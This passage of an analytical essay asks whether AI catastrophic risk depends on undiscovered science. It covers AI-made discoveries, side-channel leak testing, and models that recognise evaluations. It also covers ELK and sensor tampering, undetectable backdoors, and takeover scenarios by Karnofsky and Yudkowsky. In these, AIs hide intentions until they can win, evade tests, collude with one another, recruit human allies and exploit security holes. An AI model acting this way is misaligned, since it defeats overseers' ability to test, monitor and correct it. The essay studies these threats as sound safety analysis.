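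A counterexample can be even easier to check. The Jacobian conjecture was that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, and Claude Fable 5 found a three-dimensional map of this kind that cannot be. Anyone who knows enough algebra can verify the counterexample from a short list of polynomials.

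In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that, in the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, a flow driven by an outside force can become infinitely fast in a finite time. The result does not carry over to real fluids, which consist of molecules, because the equations stop describing them long before any speed becomes infinite. OpenAI had started after hearing a rumour that turned out to concern work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. A rumour of success is useful because it suggests that a problem can be solved. The costs of such discoveries vary enormously. The programmer Simon Willison estimates that the model's 300 billion output tokens would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 16 million tokens behind the 3SUM algorithm would have cost $800.

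None of these discoveries needed a new physical experiment or involved an unknown law of nature. Outsiders can check all of them except the encryption weaknesses by running a program, verifying a formal proof or doing some algebra. We know about them only because the systems reported them to people who wanted results. They are good evidence that AI can make such discoveries, but we can learn very little from them about whether anyone would notice a discovery that a system withheld.

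### An enzyme system with no known function

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system by searching DNA databases for 21 hours. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, equal to ten years of full-time work for one person. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. But working out what a system does takes laboratory experiments as well as its DNA sequence, and in early October nobody knew the function of this one.

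It is also unclear whether the discovery was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times in September that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them.

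If Anthropic is right, two groups found the same system independently, which makes it more likely that the system is real. If Mestre is right, the case is weaker evidence of what AI can do without guidance. Either way, a small group of people already knew about the system. Evaluators can seldom tell whether a fact is unknown to everyone or only unpublished, but the difference hardly matters for their purposes.

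### Discoveries that needed experiments

AI has contributed to discoveries that people confirmed in a laboratory, such as Krenn's simpler way to entangle light. The other best examples are a few years old, and people did most of the practical work.

Materials scientists have had trouble establishing that AI's discoveries are new. In 2023, the team behind the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new, partly because the software had misidentified disordered versions of known materials as new ones. In 2025, Microsoft described MatterGen, a program that proposes crystals with requested properties. Microsoft's collaborators made one, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and measured a stiffness within 20%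 of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that the compound was essentially the same as one reported in 1972, which was in MatterGen's training data.

A stronger case comes from plasma physics. In 2025 Wentao Yu, Justin Burton, Ilya Nemenman and a colleague at Emory University published a study of tiny plastic particles floating in an electrically charged gas. They tracked the particles in three dimensions and trained a neural network to infer the forces between them. They structured the network around what they already knew, such as that gravity and drag act on every particle.

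The network accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the forces. It confirmed that these forces are not equal and opposite, since a particle upstream in the flow of charged gas attracts the one behind it but is repelled by it. This breaks no law of motion because the surrounding gas carries away the difference. The network also showed that a particle's charge is not simply proportional to its radius and that the distance over which the force fades depends on the particle's size, contrary to two common assumptions. These are previously unknown consequences of electromagnetism, and nobody could have found them without the measurements.

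The most useful example is an antibiotic. In 2020, Jonathan Stokes, James Collins and colleagues at MIT measured how well 2,335 molecules stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and trained a neural network on the results. The network then ranked about 6,000 compounds, most of which other researchers had developed for different diseases. The team tested the 99 most promising, and 51 stopped the bacteria. One was a failed diabetes drug with a structure quite unlike that of ordinary antibiotics. The team named it halicin and used it to treat mice infected with bacteria that resist many other drugs.

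Chemists had known the molecule's formula for years, but nobody knew it was a powerful antibiotic. A reviewer who saw an order for it would have recognised a diabetes drug and had no reason to suspect a second effect. An overnight test on bacteria would have revealed that effect if the reviewer had thought to run one.

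## Can a test catch a mechanism that nobody can name?

The test that identified halicin measured only whether bacteria grew, so it would have flagged any molecule that stopped their growth. The MIT team worked out how halicin does this afterwards. This bears on premise 4, because it shows that a test can include an action that relies on a fact nobody yet knows.

A test that checks for a list of known mechanisms cannot catch one that nobody can name, but a test that checks for effects might. Its designers need to name only an outcome, such as a changed memory cell or a signal outside a sealed room, and people can often name the outcomes they fear without knowing what might cause them.

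### Finding a leak without explaining it

Hardware engineers had to choose between these approaches when they began certifying devices against side channels. A laboratory could try every known attack on a smart card, but the list keeps growing, and the testers have to be skilled in all of them. *A testing methodology for side channel resistance validation* (Goodwill, Jun and colleagues, 2015) proposed a simpler test, which checks whether the card's power use depends on the data it handles. The testers don't have to extract a key or know how anyone could. This method, called test vector leakage assessment, has become the usual one.

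The tester has the device encrypt one fixed message thousands of times and random messages thousands of times, all with the same key. Alternating between the two keeps slow changes, such as the device warming up, from affecting one group more than the other. Each encryption produces a trace, a recording of the power use at thousands of moments. At each moment, the tester compares the two groups with Welch's t statistic:

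t = (x̄_F − x̄_R) / √(s_F²/N_F + s_R²/N_R)

Here x̄ is a group's average, s is its standard deviation, and N is its number of traces. F and R stand for the fixed and random groups. The denominator is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. The device fails if t is above 4.5 or below −4.5.

Suppose the two groups of traces average 50.2 and 50.0 millivolts, each with a standard deviation of 2 millivolts. With 1,000 traces in each group, t is 0.2/0.089, or 2.2, and the device passes. With 10,000 in each, t is 0.2/0.028, or 7.1, and it fails. The calculation doesn't require knowing why the averages differ.

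If a device leaks nothing, t has only about a seven-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold at any one moment. But if a trace has 100,000 independent moments, the chance that t crosses it somewhere is about even. Goodwill and colleagues therefore ran every test on two separate sets of traces, and failed a device only if t crossed the threshold at the same moment and in the same direction in both. That cuts the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the trace to about two in a million.

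They tried the method on three devices. An unprotected smart card reached a t of 74.9, and four minutes of measurements were enough to fail it. A second unprotected device reached 190. The researchers also ran hundreds of narrower tests, each for the influence of one value inside the calculation, and some of these missed the leak. One group of 128 tests on the card never got above 4.17, and two groups on the second device peaked at 4.23 and 3.68. A tester who had relied only on those guesses about which values would leak would have passed both devices, even though they leaked badly.

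The third device passed, with a highest score of 3.94. It used masking, which splits each secret value into random parts. However, it did not let the researchers repeat an encryption with the same key and message, so they could run only the narrower tests on it.

Engineers later measured leaks that they could not explain in masked circuits, even though they had built the circuits correctly and masking schemes come with mathematical proofs of security. The leaks could depend on where the components sat on the chip. Other researchers eventually traced them to an assumption behind all the proofs, that a chip's power use is simply the sum of each part's contribution. On a real chip, the parts can affect one another.

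Explaining a leak takes separate work from detecting it. *SPARC* (Nešković, Berekovic and Ewert, 2026) uses the t statistic to find the clock cycles in which a processor design leaks, then traces the secret data through the design to find the responsible signals and instructions. One earlier method took 60 hours to do this for a design with about 100,000 cells. SPARC is faster, but it works on a simulated design and estimates power by counting bits, so it can identify only causes that its model includes. A measurement on the finished chip can also detect leaks whose causes the model leaves out.

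### What a pass leaves open

A pass applies only to the inputs and the number of traces that the tester used, as *Rosita++* (2021) points out. With N traces in each group and a standard deviation of σ, the smallest difference in averages that would fail the device is about

4.5 × σ × √(2/N)

To detect a leak a tenth as strong, the tester needs a hundred times as many traces. An attacker who measures for a month can therefore find leaks that a laboratory testing for an afternoon would miss.

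The t statistic also compares only averages. If one group's readings are all close to 10 and the other's are half 5 and half 15, t stays near zero even though the groups clearly differ. Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA*, studied a small neural network on a chip that shuffled the order of its 784 multiplications to hide them. In one setting, with 25,000 traces in each group, t never reached its threshold of 4.5. The Anderson–Darling statistic, which compares whole distributions, crossed its own threshold at three of 108,300 moments. That is weak evidence by itself, since chance would produce about 0.7 crossings in a trace that long. It is convincing because Mikulec and colleagues then used the two strongest moments to recover part of a secret number in the network. They could not do this with the moments that the t statistic picked out.

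Neither statistic would show a leak through sound or radio unless somebody recorded sound or radio. The list of things to record is short for a sealed computer, because electromagnetism is the only force through which it can usefully affect the outside. The list for a new molecule is so long that a toxicologist can measure its effects on the heart, the liver, fertility and a thousand other things and still miss the effect that matters.

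### What known laws rule out

Evaluators don't need to test for some outcomes, because known laws rule them out. Removing even one proton from a lead nucleus takes about 8 million electronvolts, while chemical reactions supply only a few electronvolts per atom, roughly two million times too little. An evaluator can therefore reject any chemical recipe for turning lead into gold without reading it, as long as the flask really holds only ordinary chemicals.

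Conservation of energy gives similar limits. A sealed computer that draws 500 watts takes in about 43 million joules a day, roughly the energy of ten kilograms of TNT. In that day it cannot release more than this amount plus the energy stored inside it at the start. An evaluator who overlooks a backup battery will set the limit too low.

Energy limits restrict information much less. At room temperature, an ideal radio receiver needs only about 3 × 10^-21 joules to receive one bit. A computer that leaked a billionth of a watt could in principle send more than 300 billion bits per second to such a receiver. Guri's display-cable transmitter sent at most 60 bytes per second. To show that a particular machine cannot send data much faster than that, evaluators need to know how strongly its wires radiate, at which frequencies, and what receivers are nearby. They then depend on a model of the device,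 and such models have often been wrong. For example, the proofs about masking were correct, but they applied to a simpler chip than the one tested.

Limits are most useful when they depend on few assumptions about the device. For example, it is safer to assume that a box contains at most a certain amount of energy than to assume that it has no way to transmit.

### Effects that appear only at full scale

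A bare sphere of pure uranium-235 sustains a chain reaction at about 50 kilograms. A tester who examined one-kilogram pieces for heat would find almost nothing, and might conclude that a larger piece was safe too. A tester who counted neutrons would do better. If each neutron in the metal leads on average to k new ones, the total number is multiplied by

M = 1/(1 − k)

so M is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Physicists can add material a little at a time, plot 1/M, and see from the slope where it will reach zero. This lets them find the dangerous mass without assembling it. But they count neutrons because a theory tells them to. Evaluators facing a mechanism that nobody had identified would not know which small signal to follow upwards, and the first full-scale trial might be the accident, as it was at Castle Bravo.

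Rare effects cause a similar problem. Suppose a fault appears once in a million hours of use. A laboratory that runs 100 machines for 1,000 hours each has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Once a million machines are in use, the fault appears about once an hour.

Yudkowsky thinks the most important tests can't be run. In MIRI's list, he argues that nobody could run a million failed attempts at nanotechnology to train a system safely, and that some problems will first appear in systems that are already dangerous. He accepts that people could provoke some of these problems early, in weaker systems, if they foresaw them. But that limits the tests to problems people can list in advance.

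### When the system recognises the test

Unlike a smart card, an AI system might be able to tell a test from real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

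That figure does not show that the model can tell tests from real use unless we also know how often it suspects a test during real use. If it is equally suspicious there, its suspicion does not help it distinguish the two. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real sessions, its suspicion multiplies the odds that it is in a test by about 19, and it could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

It also matters whether suspecting a test changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes an audit by Anthropic in which an investigator examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. The audit linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little indication of whether these choices made the model look safer or less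 safe, or by how much.

Some tests that measure effects still work when the software detects that it is being tested. A chip's power use, for example, depends on its data whatever the software's goal. But software that can control when it transmits can stop during the test. Ofria's self-copying programs got past his test in much the same way. The obvious remedy is to keep measuring after the test ends, for example by leaving the radio receiver outside the room on whenever the computer is in use. The test then becomes an alarm, which helps only if people can respond before the harm is complete.

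### The guarded vault

Even a permanent alarm depends on its sensors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, illustrated this with a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). An AI operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, calculates what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate these predicted pictures, and a search program looks for actions whose pictures they would rate highly.

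People can follow some of the action sequences, but others are far too complicated, so people can judge them only by the picture. The picture can show the diamond on its stand even if a thief has replaced it with a fake or something has tampered with the camera. Nothing in the search rules out such plans, because it selects for good pictures and not for a safe diamond. More cameras make cheating harder, but the search will then select plans that satisfy all of them. Yudkowsky makes the same point in MIRI's list when he writes that nobody knows a function of webcam pictures that guarantees that the world outside the picture is safe.

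But the predictor may contain the missing information, because to predict the picture correctly, it may have to work out that something will tamper with the camera. ARC therefore asks how to train a "reporter", a program that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced this work, describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

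People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. One reporter might learn to state what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond, while another might learn to state what a person watching the camera would believe. Both give the same answers in all the training cases, so no amount of such training favours the first, honest reporter. They differ only when the camera fools people, and nobody has the right labels for those cases.

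Each of the simple repairs could fail. People could hide some sensors from the AI, but it might infer their locations from people's past behavior. People could ask another AI to design an experiment that would expose any tampering, but running the experiment might itself cause tampering. These examples don't show how likely the repairs are to fail.

ARC offered prizes for better ideas and paid out $274,000 in 2022, but no entry solved the problem. It then turned to a different question in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*: is the predictor forecasting a visible diamond for the usual reason? The plan is to study many ordinary cases, explain why the predictor forecasts a diamond in them, and flag any new case that the explanation does not cover. If this worked, it would catch a mechanism that nobody could name, because it would only have to detect that the mechanism was unusual. It would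 also flag a harmless new way of guarding diamonds, so people would still have to decide what to do about each alarm. The method also requires a good explanation of what a large neural network is doing, which is hard to get.

Researchers have had some success with simpler versions of the problem. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to answer questions wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared. A simple program that read the models' internal activity recovered 89% of the lost accuracy in separating true statements from false ones, and 75% on questions harder than those it had trained on. An anomaly detector rated a false answer as more unusual than a true one about 95% of the time. In the same year, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, built test cases in which a system could tamper with its sensors. Their detection methods beat simple alternatives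 in most cases but were far from perfect.

These results are encouraging because they show that a network's internal activity can contain the truth when its output does not. But the experimenters knew the right answers and had planted the false ones. For a fact that no human knows, the reading program would have to extrapolate from questions people can answer to one they cannot, and the drop from 89% to 75% suggests that it works less well even when the extrapolation is small.

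### For which facts is checking easier than finding?

If evaluators could check an AI's plans directly, they would not need to read its internal calculations. Christiano claims that checking is much easier than finding, and Yudkowsky replies that people cannot work out the effects of a plan that relies on facts they lack. They are partly discussing different things. Christiano had in mind products of research, such as an AI's contributions to alignment, while Yudkowsky had in mind actions. Yudkowsky also holds that no output can be both checkable by people and powerful enough to save the world.

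Christiano is clearly right about claims that something works, as long as people can safely try it. In 2020, researchers used about 2,700 years of processor time to factor a 250-digit number into two primes, and anyone can check the answer with one multiplication. People could check the HAWK result by forging a signature. Superconductivity and Rowhammer were also easy to check.

Claims that something will not happen are much harder to check. A doctor can test whether a drug lowers blood sugar, but no single experiment shows that it does nothing else. Suppose a chip misbehaves only when it receives one particular 128-bit number. At a billion tries a second, testing every number would take about 10^22 years. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can hide a similar trigger in a machine-learning model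 so well that no practical amount of testing would find an input on which it behaved differently from a clean one. A test that looks for effects fails here because the trigger has no effect until somebody uses it.

A designer, human or machine, could instead supply a formal proof that a chip never misbehaves, and a computer could check the proof quickly. But the proof would hold only for the chip as described, and the physical chip can differ from that description, as the masked circuits showed.

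People can also check the wrong thing when nobody is trying to fool them. The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave an example in 2022 that also involves an air conditioner. Portable units with a single hose blow some of the room's air outdoors, so warm air seeps in through gaps to replace it. A second hose avoids this, yet buyers give the single-hose units good reviews because they feel the cold air at the vent and don't measure the effect on the rest of the house. The physics is publicly known, and buyers could check for the problem, but they would have to know to look for it.

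The answer depends more on what people need to know about a fact than on how obscure it is. For unknown consequences in mathematics, Christiano's view mostly holds, because a proof or a working key settles the question. For a new molecule or material, his view holds for the advertised property but not for side effects. For an unknown property of a machine, one demonstration proves that a flaw exists, but only exhaustive testing can prove that there are no others. Yudkowsky's view is strongest for a plan that nobody can test beforehand.

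Other AI systems could help with the checking, even if some of them were untrustworthy. People can confirm a flaw for themselves once a system demonstrates it, just as they confirmed the forged signature, but if a system reports that it found nothing, they have no evidence beyond the report. Yudkowsky warns in MIRI's list that an AI assigned to check another AI's design might make a deal with that AI and approve the design.

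## Does the case for catastrophic risk depend on unknown science?

Tests can't rule out every undiscovered mechanism, but that matters much less if an AI could defeat people without using one. Several writers who take the danger seriously think it could. Whether the case for catastrophic risk needs unknown science depends on which conclusion someone wants to draw: that an AI could cause a catastrophe, that the catastrophe would be sudden, or that no earlier test would have warned of it. Arguments for the first need hardly any unknown science, but arguments for the other two often do.

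### Defeat by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AIs could defeat humanity by familiar means. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes that AIs have roughly human abilities and cooperate to overthrow humanity. He asks only whether they could succeed, leaving aside whether they would want to try.

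Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level AI takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. The computers that trained it could then run it for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 300 million years. Its developer could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, reserves included, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more of themselves on each one. The estimate is rough, but it could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion much. If each copy needed 100 times as much computation, there would still be about three million of them.

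These AIs would need computers that people could not switch off. Karnofsky suggests that they could recruit human allies with money, threats or promises, and have them rent property and servers. They could also exploit ordinary security holes to appear to be still working for their owners. They could then develop weapons, including biological ones, or take control of other people's. Limiting the number of AIs would not remove the danger, because a single AI that broke into enough servers could copy itself and start the same process.

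Inventing weapons takes research, but nothing in this plan requires a regularity that people could not recognise. Most of the argument depends on the assumption that the AIs cooperate, and that assumption is its weak point. Having more copies of an AI also helps less with physical work than with thinking, because the copies can't make bacteria grow faster and they need people or robots to build anything.

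A commenter on titotal's article about nanotechnology reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. The commenter estimated that 10,000 of the best scientists, thinking for a billion years with limited computing power and no useful experiments, would have perhaps a 40% chance of working out how to build molecular nanotechnology. But the commenter considered Yudkowsky's arguments about nanotechnology mostly unimportant, because weaker AIs would have made people obsolete before any system was that capable.

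### The chess comparison

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess engine that beats every human player. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that they call predicting Stockfish's moves a "hard call", because nobody can do it, and predicting that it will win an "easy call", because anyone can. They think the outcome of a conflict with a superintelligence is also an easy call.

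Chess ratings show how such a prediction can work. A player rated d points below an opponent should expect to score, per game,

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. If the gap is 800 points, the weaker player should expect about one point from a hundred games. The formula uses no information about moves.

Chess ratings summarise past games in which both sides started with the same pieces. There is no such record for conflicts with a superintelligence, and people would start with control of the power stations, chip factories and laboratories. A grandmaster who started a queen ahead would normally beat Stockfish in a slow game. The chess comparison makes it plausible that a much better planner would win from an equal position, but we can't infer from it how large a head start would save the weaker side.

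Stockfish also wins by rules that its opponent knows, so the comparison involves no unknown science. The book's image of "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army does involve unknown science, because the cavalry would not understand the army's weapons. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review for the website Lawfare, quotes this image.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think their conclusion depends on such weapons. According to AI Frontiers, their fictional takeover story suggests that even an AI like a "moderately genius human" would win, because it could copy itself, think faster and work without breaks. *Book Review*, a long and largely sympathetic account of the book, says more bluntly that a superintelligence still gets what it wants even if you rule out every technology that people have not thought of.

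### Fields that people understand poorly

The book also gives human ignorance as a reason to expect defeat. Kraus reports its argument that a superintelligence could use scientific and technological fields that humans do not yet understand to find strategies nobody can anticipate.

The online supplement to chapter 6, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, develops this argument for biology. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can copy themselves in less than a day. Their ribosomes can build almost any protein from the right instructions. Microscopic self-copying machines are therefore possible, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a designer could improve on the natural ones, because evolution can only accumulate small changes that are each useful on their own. Suppose five genes are useful only in combination, and each is present in 10% of a population.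 Only one organism in 100,000 will have all five (0.1^5), so natural selection will almost never favour the set, but an engineer could insert all five at once.

This is good evidence that better biological machines could exist, but not that anyone could design one quickly. The supplement's own example from physics shows the difference. In 1959 Richard Feynman calculated that all the books ever written would fit in a cube an eighth of a millimetre wide, at 100 atoms per bit. More than sixty years later, the storage element of a two-terabyte memory card is nearly five times as wide as that cube and holds about a 57th as much data. Feynman was right about what physics allows, but engineers still have not built storage that dense. Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this point in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, where they write that the exact technologies are hard to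 predict, but that a superintelligence's technology would run close to physical limits.

Yudkowsky has also long expected people to be vulnerable through psychology, as his remarks on illusions and hypnosis in *AGI Ruin* show. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), doubt that intelligence helps so much here. They note that an adult is far cleverer than a dog but may still fail to persuade it to give up a bone. This is a fair warning against imagining irresistible arguments, but people, unlike dogs, can read contracts and accept bribes. An AI may not need new discoveries in psychology to get help from people. AI Frontiers mentions a language model with an account on X that asked for money to hire a server and now holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency from donations.

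### Would it be sudden?

Barak and Edelman think that by the time a hostile AI with long-term plans exists, people will have powerful AIs of their own, so the relevant contest is between that AI and people with AI engineers and advisers. They expect AI to be most useful for bounded jobs, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, whose results people can judge on their merits. They expect it to have much less advantage in strategies that unfold over years, because the world is too chaotic for anyone to predict events that far ahead.

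As evidence, they cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. If quick reasoning were the key to long-term strategy, companies would presumably choose leaders from the top 0.1%. But differences among Swedish men may be weak evidence about a machine far outside the human range. A commenter on the essay adds that the AI needs only one long-term plan that works, so showing that such plans usually fail is not enough.

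Barak and Edelman's argument makes unknown science more important. They expect AI to excel at bounded jobs, and discovering a useful molecule or a flaw in a chip is one. People can prepare if the AIs on the human side make the same discoveries and report them, but they may have no defence if the hostile AI makes a discovery first and keeps it secret, however unpredictable the world is. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the other AIs would help, because people would not know how to keep them on the human side. Kraus replies that alignment might be easier than they think, and would not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion among AIs.

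Without a shortcut, a takeover involves a lot of visible work. In a footnote, Barak and Edelman say it might require setting up many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories without anyone noticing. Kraus similarly reads the book's takeover story as a list of places where people could have stopped the AI. Developers could protect the files that contain it, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could read everything it writes. Kraus also doubts that an AI only moderately better than people could invent microscopic factories quickly.

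A new scientific discovery could remove many of these obstacles at once, which is why Yudkowsky's diamondoid bacteria are so frightening. An AI that could grow its own factories from a few vials of protein would not need companies, elections or many helpers. An AI that starts with little control over the physical world would therefore depend heavily on such a discovery to defeat humanity suddenly. The main exception is an engineered disease, which could spread quickly and might require only modest advances on what biologists already know.

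Karnofsky describes another way defeat could be sudden. Businesses and armies might spend years putting AIs in charge of vehicles, factories and weapons because it benefited them. The AIs would mostly behave well until they had a good chance of winning together, much as people who hate their government may stay quiet until a revolution looks possible. The takeover could then be quick, though it would follow a long build-up that everyone had seen and approved of. In this scenario, how sudden the takeover is depends on how much control people have already given up, and no new science is necessary.

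People might also notice a slow takeover and fail to stop it. *Book Review* gives the example of leaded petrol, which stayed on sale for decades despite clear warnings. Kraus finds the book's story too pessimistic about this. Its AI, Sable, can prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Sable's developers do almost no safety testing and governments have no meaningful rules for it. In reality, by late 2026 companies and the British government were testing advanced systems for dangerous behaviour. Kraus was right that people would respond, but testing a system is much easier than agreeing to give it up.

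### Would a test have warned?

Evaluators who worry about Karnofsky's scenario know what to measure. They can estimate how many copies of a system its developer could run, and test whether it can find security holes, earn money or persuade people to help it. Their results may be wrong, but they don't need new science to run these tests. If the danger comes from a fact that nobody knows, they can't test specifically whether the system can use that fact.

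Tests of what a system intends can fail without any unknown science. Karnofsky's AIs behave well because they are waiting, and a system that recognises a test can also behave well during it. Someone who says that no test would have warned us may therefore mean that no test would have revealed what the system could do, or that none would have revealed what it intended. The first claim relies heavily on unknown facts, and the second mainly on deception.

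Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that tests on AIs too weak to kill everyone tell us little about the first AI that can. Kraus objects that they never make clear why they expect such a clean break between the two. A new scientific fact could produce one, because a system that learns how to make a dangerous molecule may become much more dangerous without becoming noticeably more intelligent. How likely this is depends on whether such facts exist and whether an AI could discover them.

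### Dangerous facts, whoever finds them

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, thinks the existence of scientific facts unknown to an AI's human evaluators is the central problem. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he asks whether there is an easy recipe for ending humanity that people have been too stupid to find but a superintelligence could find. In a 2025 essay, he calls this a "recipe for ruin", which would be cheap and easy to make and would kill everyone or nearly everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World hypothesis is that such recipes exist.

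A recipe would be dangerous whether a rogue AI or a person with an obedient AI used it. If one adult in a million would use it, the world would contain several thousand such people. Nielsen cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, some of whose leaders set out to cause an apocalypse in the 1990s. A historian he quotes says the police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens, and Nielsen worries that AI would give such groups the competence they have lacked.

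Nielsen therefore thinks that people who work only on keeping AI under control are solving the wrong problem, since an AI that always obeys its user would also obey a member of Aum Shinrikyo. Their work may make things worse, because controllable systems sell better and attract more investment, and others can remove the safeguards. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made one freely available model far more helpful for making pandemic agents.

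Nobody knows whether a recipe for ruin exists, and Nielsen offers candidates but no proof. Researchers modifying mousepox once accidentally made a version that killed even vaccinated mice, which suggests that small changes to a virus can have terrible effects its makers did not foresee. Another candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Some scientists think that immune systems would fail to recognise them and that they could spread unchecked. Several researchers who had been working towards mirror life stopped and published a warning, although nobody had made such an organism. This is encouraging because they recognised the danger by reasoning about known biology, before any experiment could reveal it.

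Of these arguments, Nielsen's depends most on undiscovered science. If there are no recipes for ruin, Karnofsky's AIs would still be dangerous, but Nielsen would have much less to fear from people with obedient AIs. If recipes do exist, the usual defences may not work against them. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, said he knew a way to make a bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. Governments can still limit who builds such a bomb, because they know it needs enriched uranium or plutonium and can guard both. If they did not know about a recipe, they could not limit its use this way, because they would not know which ingredients to guard.
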